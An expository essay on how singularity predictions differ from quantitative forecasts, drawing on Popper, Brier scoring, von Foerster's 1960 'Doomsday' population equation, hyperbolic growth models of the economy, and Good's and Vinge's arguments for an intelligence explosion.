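# How singularity predictions differ from quantitative forecasts about AI

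## What counts as prophecy, anticipation and forecast

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so alien that earlier trends and understanding no longer apply. Writers have predicted one since the mid-twentieth century, usually caused by artificial intelligence, and some have named a year. A quantitative forecast gives a probability, or a range with a probability, for a defined event by a defined date. Weather services publish such forecasts every day, and people now publish them about AI.

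Readers easily confuse singularity predictions with quantitative forecasts because both can name a year. Anyone can grade a forecast once its date has passed, but a singularity prediction is harder to grade, partly because its author seldom says how sure they are and partly because "singularity" can refer to several different events.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature. One, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, is nearly the opposite of the popular idea. Three matter most for judging predictions: a formula that reaches infinity, runaway growth in machine intelligence, and a limit beyond which prediction fails.

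The formula comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where its value shoots off to infinity. Let X stand for the amount of technology or knowledge in the world, and suppose that it grows by the rule

$$X'(t) = g\,X(t)^{\varphi}$$

Here X′ is the speed of growth, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people to produce more of it. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. With g at 0.01 per year, X keeps doubling about every 69 years and never reaches infinity. If φ is 2 and X starts at 1, the solution is X(t) = 1/(1 − 0.01t). X then takes 50 years to double, 25 years to double again, and 12.5 years to double a third time. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and in year 100 the formula divides by zero. This is hyperbolic growth, and any φ above 1 produces it, along with a specific date at which X becomes infinite.

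Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date when the equation reaches infinity needs interpretation. Some economists have rejected such equations because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, because a model can fit present growth well and stop applying before that date. On this view, which Sandberg takes from the physicist Didier Sornette, the infinity marks a coming "change of regime". This defence is fair, but it changes the prediction substantially. An equation that reaches infinity in year 100 now predicts only that something will change before then, not what will change.

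The idea of a runaway in machine intelligence is a causal story rather than a plotted trend. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The story includes a threshold at which the runaway begins, such as the point when AI can improve AI without people. It doesn't include a date, so someone can accept every step without knowing whether the threshold is five years away or five hundred.

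"Singularity" can also mean a limit on prediction. The novelist and mathematician Vinge described "a point where our old models must be discarded" in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of AI risk, regards this as the original sense of the term and explains its strong form with chess. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, nobody can foresee what a mind much smarter than any human would do.

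Yudkowsky's list of three schools has accelerating change in place of the formula. So do Sandberg's main groupings, since few people, if any, think infinite progress plausible. Yudkowsky argues that the schools support each other in their modest versions but tend to contradict each other in their strong versions. For example, a writer might extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. That writer has assumed that the world after that arrival is predictable, which contradicts the strong version of the limit, and that progress will continue at its old pace, which contradicts the strong version of the runaway.

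The limit applies only to what happens after superhuman AI exists, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. A person can put a probability on such AI existing by 2040 while claiming to know nothing about what would follow.

### Popper on prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper drew the classic line between scientific prediction and prophecy in his criticism of Marxism. He rejected "historicism", the belief that history has a plot and that anyone who works it out can foretell the future. Historicists argue that if astronomers can predict eclipses, social scientists should be able to predict revolutions.

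In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper writes that scientific predictions are ordinarily conditional. If the water in a kettle gets hot enough, for example, it will boil. An example from economics is that a black market will develop if there are shortages, price controls and no effective punishment. Scientists can sometimes make unconditional predictions too. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever, and knows that it brings a rash, can predict that the patient will have a rash. This prediction is based on a conditional law and a finding that the condition holds. A prophecy is also unconditional, but it lacks that basis. Popper remarked that it might be based on a dream, and might even come true by accident.

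Eclipse predictions are flat predictions with both supports in place, even over very long periods. Popper thought they were a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him as saying that long-term prophecy of this kind works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Unlike modern society, the solar system happens to be one, because empty space shields it from outside interference.

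Two more of Popper's arguments bear directly on technology. He accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds universally, whereas a trend is a fact about a particular stretch of history and can stop when the conditions behind it change. Moore's law is a trend in this sense, despite its name. Popper also argued that no one can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on what people discover, and no one can know scientifically today what people will only discover tomorrow.

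In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone applies this criticism to the singularity. Perone argues that futurists use exponential "laws" as Marxists used laws of historical development, which gives personal opinions about the future a scientific standing. Perone objects to that standing without calling the predictions false or unimportant, and the objection seems right when a prediction gives only a date. "If machines become able to design better machines, progress will run away" is a conditional statement, and Popper accepts statements of this kind as legitimate predictions, whether or not they turn out to be true. "The runaway will begin in 2050" also needs a reason to believe that the condition will hold by then, and a trend line is a weak reason by Popper's standard.

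But that standard may be too strict. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Richard Hudelson replied that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible. Taken at full strength, the argument from knowledge would also rule out much more than singularity predictions, because any estimate of when AI will reach some level, however careful, is an estimate about future discoveries. Popper himself limited the argument in a preface, which the blog naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?* He allowed predictions that certain developments "will take place under certain conditions", and excluded historical prediction only so far as new knowledge may influence events.

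AI forecasters make the kind of prediction that Popper excluded. Their best answer is that one can judge *whether* a discovery will come without knowing *what* it is. A mathematician may think it 60% likely that someone will settle a conjecture within ten years without knowing how the proof will go. That estimate doesn't follow from any law, and the mathematician doesn't claim it does, so its credibility has to come from how their earlier estimates turned out. Forecasters mostly judge predictions by this kind of track record rather than by how they were derived, which was Popper's concern.

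A prophecy is a statement that an event will happen, with no probability and no agreed way to test it. The term is not an insult, and a prophecy can be correct.

### Anticipation

Some people talk about the future to guide action rather than to predict it, which the futures researcher Roberto Poli calls anticipation. *Introducing anticipation* (Poli, 2017) describes anticipation as using the future in action. *The anticipatory perspective*, a text from the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) in South Africa, gives it two compulsory parts, a look ahead and an action that uses the result. Taking an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast therefore counts as anticipation, but the forecast alone does not. The look ahead can come from outside, like the forecast, or from a person's own expectations.

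Riel Miller, who led UNESCO's work on foresight, built a teaching programme around a related idea, "futures literacy". In *Transforming the Future*, Miller defines it as the skill of deciding why and how to bring an imagined future into the present. Miller said in Climate-KIC's *Interview about Futures Literacy with Riel Miller, Head of Foresight at UNESCO* (2019) that the future "can only be imaginary", so Miller's approach is to examine the assumptions people use to imagine it.

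Poli's definition of anticipation is broad. It covers both someone who sells a house because a preacher has announced the end of the world and someone who buys insurance. In a narrower sense, anticipation means preparing for several possible futures without claiming which will happen. Buying insurance still qualifies, but the house sale doesn't because the seller is acting on a single prediction. A government anticipates in this narrower sense when it drafts one plan for AI that replaces most clerical work within five years and another for AI that stalls. If AI stalls, nobody can fairly accuse the government of a failed prediction, because it made none. People can still ask whether the plans were useful or left out the future that came.

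The same freedom makes it convenient for an author whose date has passed to call the prediction an anticipation and say the date was only ever meant to make people think. Sometimes that is true, and readers can usually tell from the original text.

### Projection and forecast

Demographers face a similar difficulty and have written about it for longer. A demographic projection calculates what would follow if stated assumptions held, without claiming that they will. It is a numerical form of Popper's conditional prediction, such as "if birth and death rates stay as they are, the population in 2050 will be so many million."

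Keyfitz (1982) observed in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* that demographers in official agencies protected themselves by calling their figures projections, while everyone else used the figures as forecasts. The demographers' defence also failed because the agencies described their assumptions vaguely or not at all, so nobody could derive the published numbers from them. Keyfitz therefore judged the projections as forecasts. In an earlier article, he had compared 1,000 population forecasts with what later happened and found ample room for improvement.

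Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, is more forgiving. People cannot plan without some picture of the future, but a statistical office cannot take responsibility for describing the future before it happens, because that is impossible. The office is therefore responsible only for the arithmetic, and users are responsible for deciding to believe the result. Keyfitz also blames the word "forecast", which has two meanings. Saying that a crank forecasts the end of the world means only that he said something about the future, while saying that a meteorologist forecast this year's drought also means that the drought happened.

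*Doomsday*, a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, is an example from the singularity literature of a projection turning into a prediction. Its title gives the date 13 November 2026 without qualification, and its subtitle states the condition on which that date depends.

Keyfitz complained that agencies often published a high and a low figure around the main one without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them. The same range is a modest claim if that chance is 50% and a very bold one if it is 99.9%. A reader who isn't told the probability learns little more than the middle figure. The complaint matters just as much for AI, where a prediction of "between 2030 and 2060" has the same defect unless it comes with a probability.

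### How to score a forecast

For example, a forecaster in January 2027 might give a 70% probability that a European city will run a bus line with no driver aboard by the end of 2028.

A forecast can be scored only if its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened, are fixed in advance. For a forecast about a driverless bus line in 2028, the criteria would specify whether a shuttle in a car park counts, whether the line must run for a month or just one afternoon, and whether an employee may sit on board ready to brake. They usually also name a source or a referee. Writing them is tedious, but much of a forecast's quality depends on them, because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the event occurred.

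If the criteria are sound, a forecast can be scored once the date arrives. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave the bus line a 0.7 probability of running scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it runs and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1, which goes to a forecaster who was certain of the wrong answer. The scores are then averaged over many questions.

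Squaring the gap may look arbitrary, but it has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't control the right-hand term, which reflects luck in the world. The left-hand term falls to its minimum of zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, where lower is better, while hedging at 50% scores 0.25 and claiming certainty scores 0.30.

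"The singularity will arrive in 2050" can't be scored this way, even if everyone agreed on what would count as a singularity, because it gives no probability p. The reader has to make one up, and the score depends entirely on that choice. If the author is certain that the singularity will come by the end of 2050, the score will be 0 or 1. If 2050 is the date by which the author thinks it as likely as not, the score will be 0.25 whatever happens. If 2050 is only the most likely single year, with a 5% chance, the score will be a poor 0.90 if the singularity arrives that year and almost 0 if it doesn't.

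An author can easily make a predicted date scorable by giving probabilities for arrival by 2030, 2040, 2050 and so on. Each probability is then a forecast like the one about the bus.

Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. One outcome therefore cannot show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. If an event given 70% doesn't happen, the forecaster gets a poor score on that question, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees about three in ten such forecasts fail. Ten forecasts may also be too few, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten independent events will still see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time. With a hundred such forecasts, fifty or fewer successes would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

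If a predicted event doesn't happen, that is stronger evidence against a forecast of 99% than against one of 70%, and it proves a forecast of 100% wrong. A prophecy meant literally amounts to a forecast of 100%, so it can be proved wrong in the same way.

A good forecasting record can mislead in two ways. First, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. That 30% is the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and a skilled forecaster has to be more accurate than someone who always predicts it. Second, the outcomes of questions about AI are correlated. If progress is faster than a forecaster expected, forecasts about fifty different tests may all be wrong for that one reason,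 so they should count as closer to one mistake than fifty.

### One sentence, several uses

The same sentence can be a prophecy, an anticipation or a forecast, depending on how it is used. "AI will do most office work by 2035" is a prophecy when a speaker announces it from a stage. It is an anticipation when a university writes it down as one of four scenarios and plans courses for each. It is a forecast when somebody gives it a 40% probability, defines office work and names the organisation whose statistics will be used to check it. It is a projection when an economist derives it from an assumed rate of adoption. People quote such sentences without their context, so readers can't tell which use was intended.

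People also confuse measurements with forecasts. In current AI research, a "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. The term does not refer to how far ahead a prediction looks. A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the system itself takes. This measurement describes what the system can do now. "If the horizon keeps doubling at this rate, it will reach a month of work in 2028" is a projection, and it becomes a forecast only when someone says how likely the condition or the result is.

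Since the wording is such a poor guide, it is better to put the same five questions to every dated claim about AI:

1. Is the event defined? Two people who disagree about AI should be able to agree, afterwards, on whether it happened.
2. Is there a probability? A range of years counts only if its author says how likely the truth is to fall inside it.
3. What produces the date? It may come out of an equation, a trend line, a survey, a model with stated assumptions or one person's judgement, and each of these goes wrong in its own way.
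4. What would count against it? This is harder than it looks, even in physics. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose objection to Popper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, asked what would have happened if astronomers had not found Neptune where Newton's theory placed it. They would have blamed the atmosphere, or an unseen belt of asteroids, and kept the theory. A missed date seldom kills the idea behind it, so it matters what the author agreed beforehand to treat as a failure.
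5. How did its author revise it? Changing a forecast as evidence comes in is good practice, provided that the old number stays on the record beside the new one. Popper described the other way of doing it, in a passage that Perone quotes: prophets run little risk of exposure, because they can always fall back on less sweeping predictions, and "the boundaries between these and augury are fluid".

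## Von Foerster's equation and 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, published the *Doomsday* paper with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot in *Science* on 4 November 1960. In their equation, the human population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

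Von Foerster's singularity date is one of the few old enough to check, and because it came with an explicit equation, readers can see exactly where it went wrong. Economists later applied the same mathematics to world output, which brought it into arguments about AI.

### An equation in which crowding helps

Population models usually start from one rule. If N is the number of individuals, and a is births minus deaths per individual per year, then

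$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN$$

If *a* stays constant, the population grows exponentially. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the example of bacteria with warmth and unlimited food, which double every few hours. Real bacteria run short of food and space, so biologists often let *a* fall as *N* rises. Growth then slows and the population levels off, giving an S-shaped curve that fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

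Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might behave in the opposite way. Flies compete with one another, but people can talk and therefore cooperate. In the language of game theory, a large enough coalition turns many competing players into a single player whose only opponent is nature. A big population might then protect and feed itself better than a small one, in which case a would rise with N. The authors tried a simple rule of this kind:

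$$a = a_0 N^{1/k}$$

Here a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from data. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}$$

This is the growth rule from the previous section, with φ equal to 1 + 1/k. Any positive k puts φ above 1, so the growth is hyperbolic. The easiest way to find the date is to follow the quantity N^(−1/k), which shrinks as the population grows. Its rate of change is

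$$\frac{d}{dt}\,N^{-1/k} = -\frac{a_0}{k}$$

The right-hand side is constant, so the quantity falls in a straight line and must eventually reach zero. Call that date t₀. On that date N is infinite, and before it

$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}, \qquad K = \left(\frac{k}{a_0}\right)^k$$

The growth rate at any moment is k/(t₀ − t), so it depends only on k and the time left. The population doubles in

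$$\left(1 - 2^{-1/k}\right)(t_0 - t)$$

years. If k is 1, each doubling takes exactly half of the time that remains.

### Where the date came from

The authors searched encyclopaedias, almanacs and demographic studies and found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped any that seemed to be copies of others. Then they chose the three constants that gave the smallest squared errors:

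- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009
- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is impressive for three constants and nearly two thousand years.

With k at 0.99, each doubling takes 0.503 of the remaining time. (A scan of the paper shows 0.445, which doesn't follow from the formula.) In 1960 the doubling time was therefore about 34 years. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

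The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, but the error range runs from 2021 to 2032, which is too wide to identify a day or even a year. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, "It was a joke." Von Foerster and his coauthors also didn't say how likely the true date was to fall inside their range, an omission Keyfitz criticized in official population figures. Elsewhere in the paper, they gave a looser margin of about ten years.

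Von Foerster and his colleagues defended the extrapolation by observing that 2026 lay only 4% beyond their last data point. That figure is correct if one counts years from the birth of Christ, but it doesn't reflect how much growth the extrapolation required. By their own formula, the population had doubled a little less than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

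Von Foerster and his colleagues also wrote that, using the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Since no doomsday had happened, they could only measure these imaginary forecasts against their own predicted date, so the forecasts aren't a track record. The estimate of t₀ was settling down as data accumulated, but it could have been settling on the wrong date.

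The authors also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, but they made no similar allowance for the decades just before 2026.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

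The table sets the formula's results beside the United Nations' 2024 estimates of what the population actually was.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Actual population compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
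| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 70% below |

The historian Alan MacEachern, in an essay republished by Mapping Ignorance as *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), calls the predictions remarkably accurate until around 1993, when the population began to fall behind them. The table supports that date but suggests that the earlier predictions were less accurate than he says. The formula was too low for three decades, and by 1970 its error was nearly twice its typical 7% error on the historical data. Part of the close match around 1993 came from the predicted and actual population curves crossing.

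Commentators at the time could see that the population was running above the curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later contributions to *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Both titles fairly described the total population, which in 1987 was about 8% higher than the formula predicted.

The formula's failure showed up much earlier in growth rates than in total population. In the 1960s the population grew by about 2.0% a year, while the formula implied only 1.6%. The two rates were about equal in the 1970s. In the 1980s the population grew by 1.8% a year while the formula implied 2.4%, and in the 1990s it grew by 1.5% while the formula implied 3.2%. The rule that larger populations grow faster had therefore already broken down by the time Umpleby wrote. The total still seemed to fit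 because it included the extra people from the 1960s, and the formula's total did not catch up with the actual one until 1993.

The economist Javier Birchenall made this distinction in a retrospective on the paper in *Science* in October 2026. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports his argument that the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s, women in developed countries were having too few children to replace the population, and birth rates in poorer countries were falling faster. However, in the 1960s and 1970s the formula did better than conventional demographic forecasts, which were repeatedly too low.

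Some of the failure was foreseeable in 1960. The world's population cannot grow faster than its birth rate, even if nobody dies. There were then roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, which caps growth at about 3.5% a year. The growth rate given by the formula passed 3.5% in the late 1990s. After that, the formula could hold only if the birth rate rose above its 1960 level, even with no deaths. By 2017 the formula gave growth of 10% a year, and no human birth rate has come near that.

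The real population left the curve long before it met that limit, because birth rates fell. They are now slightly less than half their 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance. Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", Cohen told Gibbs. The equation indeed has no term for such a choice, but von Foerster and his coauthors did discuss smaller families at the end of the paper and were in favor of them.

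### A failed forecast or a warning?

*Science* printed several letters about the paper in 1961, and in April 1962 it published the same authors' "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction in that title suggests an obvious defence of the original paper. Its subtitle made the prediction conditional on the population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. The population did not, so the conditional statement has not been disproved.

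The defence works for the subtitle but not for everything else in the paper. The sentence "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" is worded as a forecast. The paper also hypothesised that a human population able to communicate grows faster as it gets larger. That hypothesis was the reason to treat the curve as more than a good fit to past data, and sixty years of data now count against it.

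The evidence suggests that von Foerster and his co-authors did not believe in the date. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster "does not really believe" in the infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for birth control. MacEachern told Gibbs much the same in 2026. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) examines von Foerster's papers, which show some care over the comedy. An early version said people would "choke" to death on the appointed day, but he and his co-authors changed this to "squeezed".

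But von Foerster, who had trained as a magician in Austria, never admitted in print that any of it was a performance, and he wrote spirited replies to critics. *Science* once sent him a letter it was about to print, and he wrote a withering rebuttal. At the last moment he learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry. MacEachern concludes that von Foerster's exact intentions remain unclear.

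Birchenall's retrospective treats the paper as a prediction that succeeded for a while and then failed. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) objects that this overlooks the paper's tongue-in-cheek character. Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster and reports that von Foerster wanted to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha also thinks the paper's deeper lesson is that past data cannot predict a system able to regulate itself.

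The first of these claims fits the paper well. The second fits von Foerster's wider work in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, better than it fits the paper, where the authors stressed how closely the past data followed their curve. They did say that humanity could take control of its numbers through what they called a "peoplo-stat", but they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and to need deliberate measures, such as legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

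"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for controlling the world's population, which would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. Some governments used coercion, most famously China's, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children as contraception, schooling and paid work for women spread. The paper was famous for a few weeks, and no one has shown that it changed birth rates anywhere.

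In November 1960 a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, read about von Foerster's doomsday prediction in *Time* and wrote him a letter, which MacEachern found in the archive. She was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters, and she described other women who had no safe way to avoid pregnancy. If women could have only the children they wished for, she wrote, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Her prediction was conditional, like his, but it included a cause that his equation left out, and it has held up much better.

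The paper was a warning and its exact date was a joke, but the hypothesis that produced the year was still wrong. Shendruk places von Foerster in a tradition of about 280 dated doomsday predictions, the earliest from the Jewish revolt against Rome in 66–70 CE. That is a little harsh, because he published his data, his equation and an error range, which allowed others to work out when and why he went wrong.

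### New dates from the same curve

In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the fit with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. According to the abstract, growth went through stages rather than following the single hyperbola of 1960. It was at first exponential and extremely slow, gradually became faster than exponential, and turned hyperbolic only around 1700. Yakovenko links that last change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. The hyperbola for this last stage has a singularity in 2030, a few years after von Foerster's date.

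When k is 1, the quantity 1/N falls in a straight line towards zero, so a departure from the hyperbola is easy to see on a graph. Yakovenko finds that in the 21st century the line bends away before it gets there. He replaces the hyperbola with

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_s - t)^2 + \tau^2}}$$

where C is a constant, t_s is still 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 the τ hardly matters and the curve is von Foerster's. Close to 2030 it prevents the division by zero, and the infinity becomes a peak.

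Sandberg and Sornette interpret such infinities as signs of a "change of regime". That change came some sixty years before the 2026 date, when population growth began to slow. Nothing in the 1960 equation indicated the timing or direction of the change.

Yakovenko's new curve also makes a risky prediction. It is symmetrical, so if it keeps holding, the population will stop growing around 2030 and return to its 1998 level of about six billion by 2062. The United Nations' 2024 projections have the population growing until the 2080s. One of the two will be clearly wrong within a decade or so. Yakovenko's curve seems more likely to be wrong, because it doesn't account for births, deaths or ages. The UN's projections use all three, and a population with many young adults can keep growing for decades after families become small.

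The hyperbola reached economics through a theory of where ideas come from. The economist Michael Kremer set it out in 1993. Suppose that technology, A, determines how many people the land can feed, and that the population always grows to that limit, so that N is proportional to A. Suppose also that every person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, so that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people:

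$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = gN$$

Since N keeps pace with A, the population also grows at the rate gN. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, and his fit gave 0.99. More people have more ideas, which produce more food, which supports more people.

Kremer tested the pattern on population estimates going back about a million years and found broad support. TechSpot reports two problems with that evidence. First, adding United Nations data up to 2023 weakens the link between population size and growth, because the few recent observations have by far the largest populations. Second, researchers infer the ancient figures from sparse archaeology and assumptions about technology and land use, so the figures may fit a theory that ties population to technology partly because of those assumptions.

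In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied hyperbolic growth to the world economy. He used estimates of gross world product, the total value of everything people produce, from 10,000 BCE onwards. Von Foerster's equation gives a single path, but Roodman added random shocks to it, so his model produces many possible futures, each with its own date for the explosion. The median is 2047.

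Roodman's model is closer to a forecast than anything in the 1960 paper because it attaches probabilities to dates. But those probabilities cover only random variation within the model, not the chance that the model itself is wrong. A wrong model accounted for nearly all the error in von Foerster's prediction. Roodman concluded that if the long pattern of history continued, another economic explosion was likely and AI was its most plausible cause, though he didn't expect output to become infinite.

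People can check a date like 2047 early by watching the growth rate, as they could with population in the 1980s. In the simplest hyperbola, with k at 1, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, so an explosion in 2047 would mean growth of 5% in 2027 and 10% in 2037. Roodman's model is more complicated and allows for random setbacks, but it also needs growth to speed up well before the explosion. So far, growth in world output has slowed, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% a year in recent decades.

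### Could AI restart the feedback?

The blogger Scott Alexander offered an explanation for the slowdown in a 2019 essay, "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled". Alexander argues that for most of history, the world economy took less and less time to double, a trend that pointed to infinite growth in the early 21st century. The doubling time stopped shrinking around 1960. Until then, greater wealth had fed more people, some of whom made discoveries that increased wealth further. Once families began to limit their size, extra wealth went instead into comfort and into machines such as tractors, which can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything.

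AI might restore the feedback loop. If money can buy AI systems that do research, then growth pays for more researchers, who produce more growth. Alexander points out that this only requires that spending more money produces more AI researchers, and that they wouldn't have to be much cleverer than people. Hyperbolic growth would then resume until some other bottleneck stopped it.

Alexander calls the essay very speculative and admits that parts of it depend on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye. Its logic can be tested separately from the graphs, and it fits the years since 1960 poorly. In Kremer's equation, the speed of progress depends on how many people there are, not on how fast their number is growing. The population has risen from 3.0 to 8.3 billion since 1960, so technology should now be improving almost three times as fast as it did then. Economic growth has shown no such acceleration.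 As Alexander notes, the share of people working as researchers also grew, which should have sped up progress even more.

Something else must have been holding progress back, and Alexander names the likeliest candidate, which is that people make the easy discoveries first. One can add this to the equation. Let R be the amount of research, let δ be a constant, and let β measure how quickly new ideas become harder to find:

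$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R A^{1-\beta}$$

If β is zero, this is Kremer's rule. Now suppose that society spends a fixed share of its output on AI researchers, and that output is proportional to A. Then R is also proportional to A, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{2-\beta}$$

Hyperbolic growth requires an exponent above 1, so β must be below 1. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is higher, growth slows down even though the loop is closed. Spending money on more researchers is therefore not enough to restore the singularity. Each round of discoveries must also fund more new research than the added difficulty of the next round uses up. Progress since 1960 has been slow despite many more researchers, which is a reason to doubt that this condition holds for technology as a whole.

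The best reply on Alexander's behalf is that AI could change more than research. The calculation above assumes that people still do the rest of the work, so output can rise only as fast as technology. Suppose instead that machines could run the factories and build more machines. Output would then be proportional to A multiplied by the number of machines, and both would grow. If a fixed share of output went into new machines and a fixed share of the machines did research, growth would be hyperbolic for any value of β, however hard ideas became to find. The argument therefore depends less on how clever the machines doing research are than on how much of the economy can run without people. A few tasks that still needed people, or slow experiments that more thinking could not speed up, might be enough to limit the whole economy to their pace.

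Even if the feedback returns, the old dates won't apply, because the t₀ in a hyperbola depends on the strength of the feedback and on where growth starts. Von Foerster's 2026 and Yakovenko's 2030 came from past rates of human population growth. A loop that runs through AI would have different constants, and it would start only when AI could do the research. Some models of AI progress estimate such constants directly and also produce doubling times that keep shrinking. If one gives a date near 2030, its agreement with the population curves is a coincidence and doesn't make the date more likely.

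## Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published five years after the *Doomsday* paper, the British statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop that runs through machines instead of population. He gave no equation for it. In 1993 Vernor Vinge built on Good's argument and added dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left.

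### Good's argument, step by step

Alan Turing said before Good did, in 1951, that he expected machines to overtake people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds Good's mechanism in a text from 1959, but the version people quote is from 1965. It first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, and the rest of the argument follows from that definition in steps.

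1. People will build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be better at it than people are.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first machine, the second can be better than the first.
4. The second machine is a better designer than the first, so it can design a third that is better still, and so on.

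Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

The first step is a prediction about engineering. The second follows from the definition, and the third nearly does (in *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplies the part Good left unstated). The fourth doesn't follow, because machines can keep improving forever without improving much in total. Suppose one redesign adds 10% to a machine's intelligence, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above where it began. If every redesign adds 10%, intelligence has more than doubled after eight redesigns and grown more than a hundredfold after 49. An explosion needs something like the second pattern, but Good's steps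 are compatible with either.

The steps also leave open how long each redesign takes. Chalmers treats this as a separate idea, the "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is hyperbolic growth again. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop this growth somewhere, though perhaps far above the human level.

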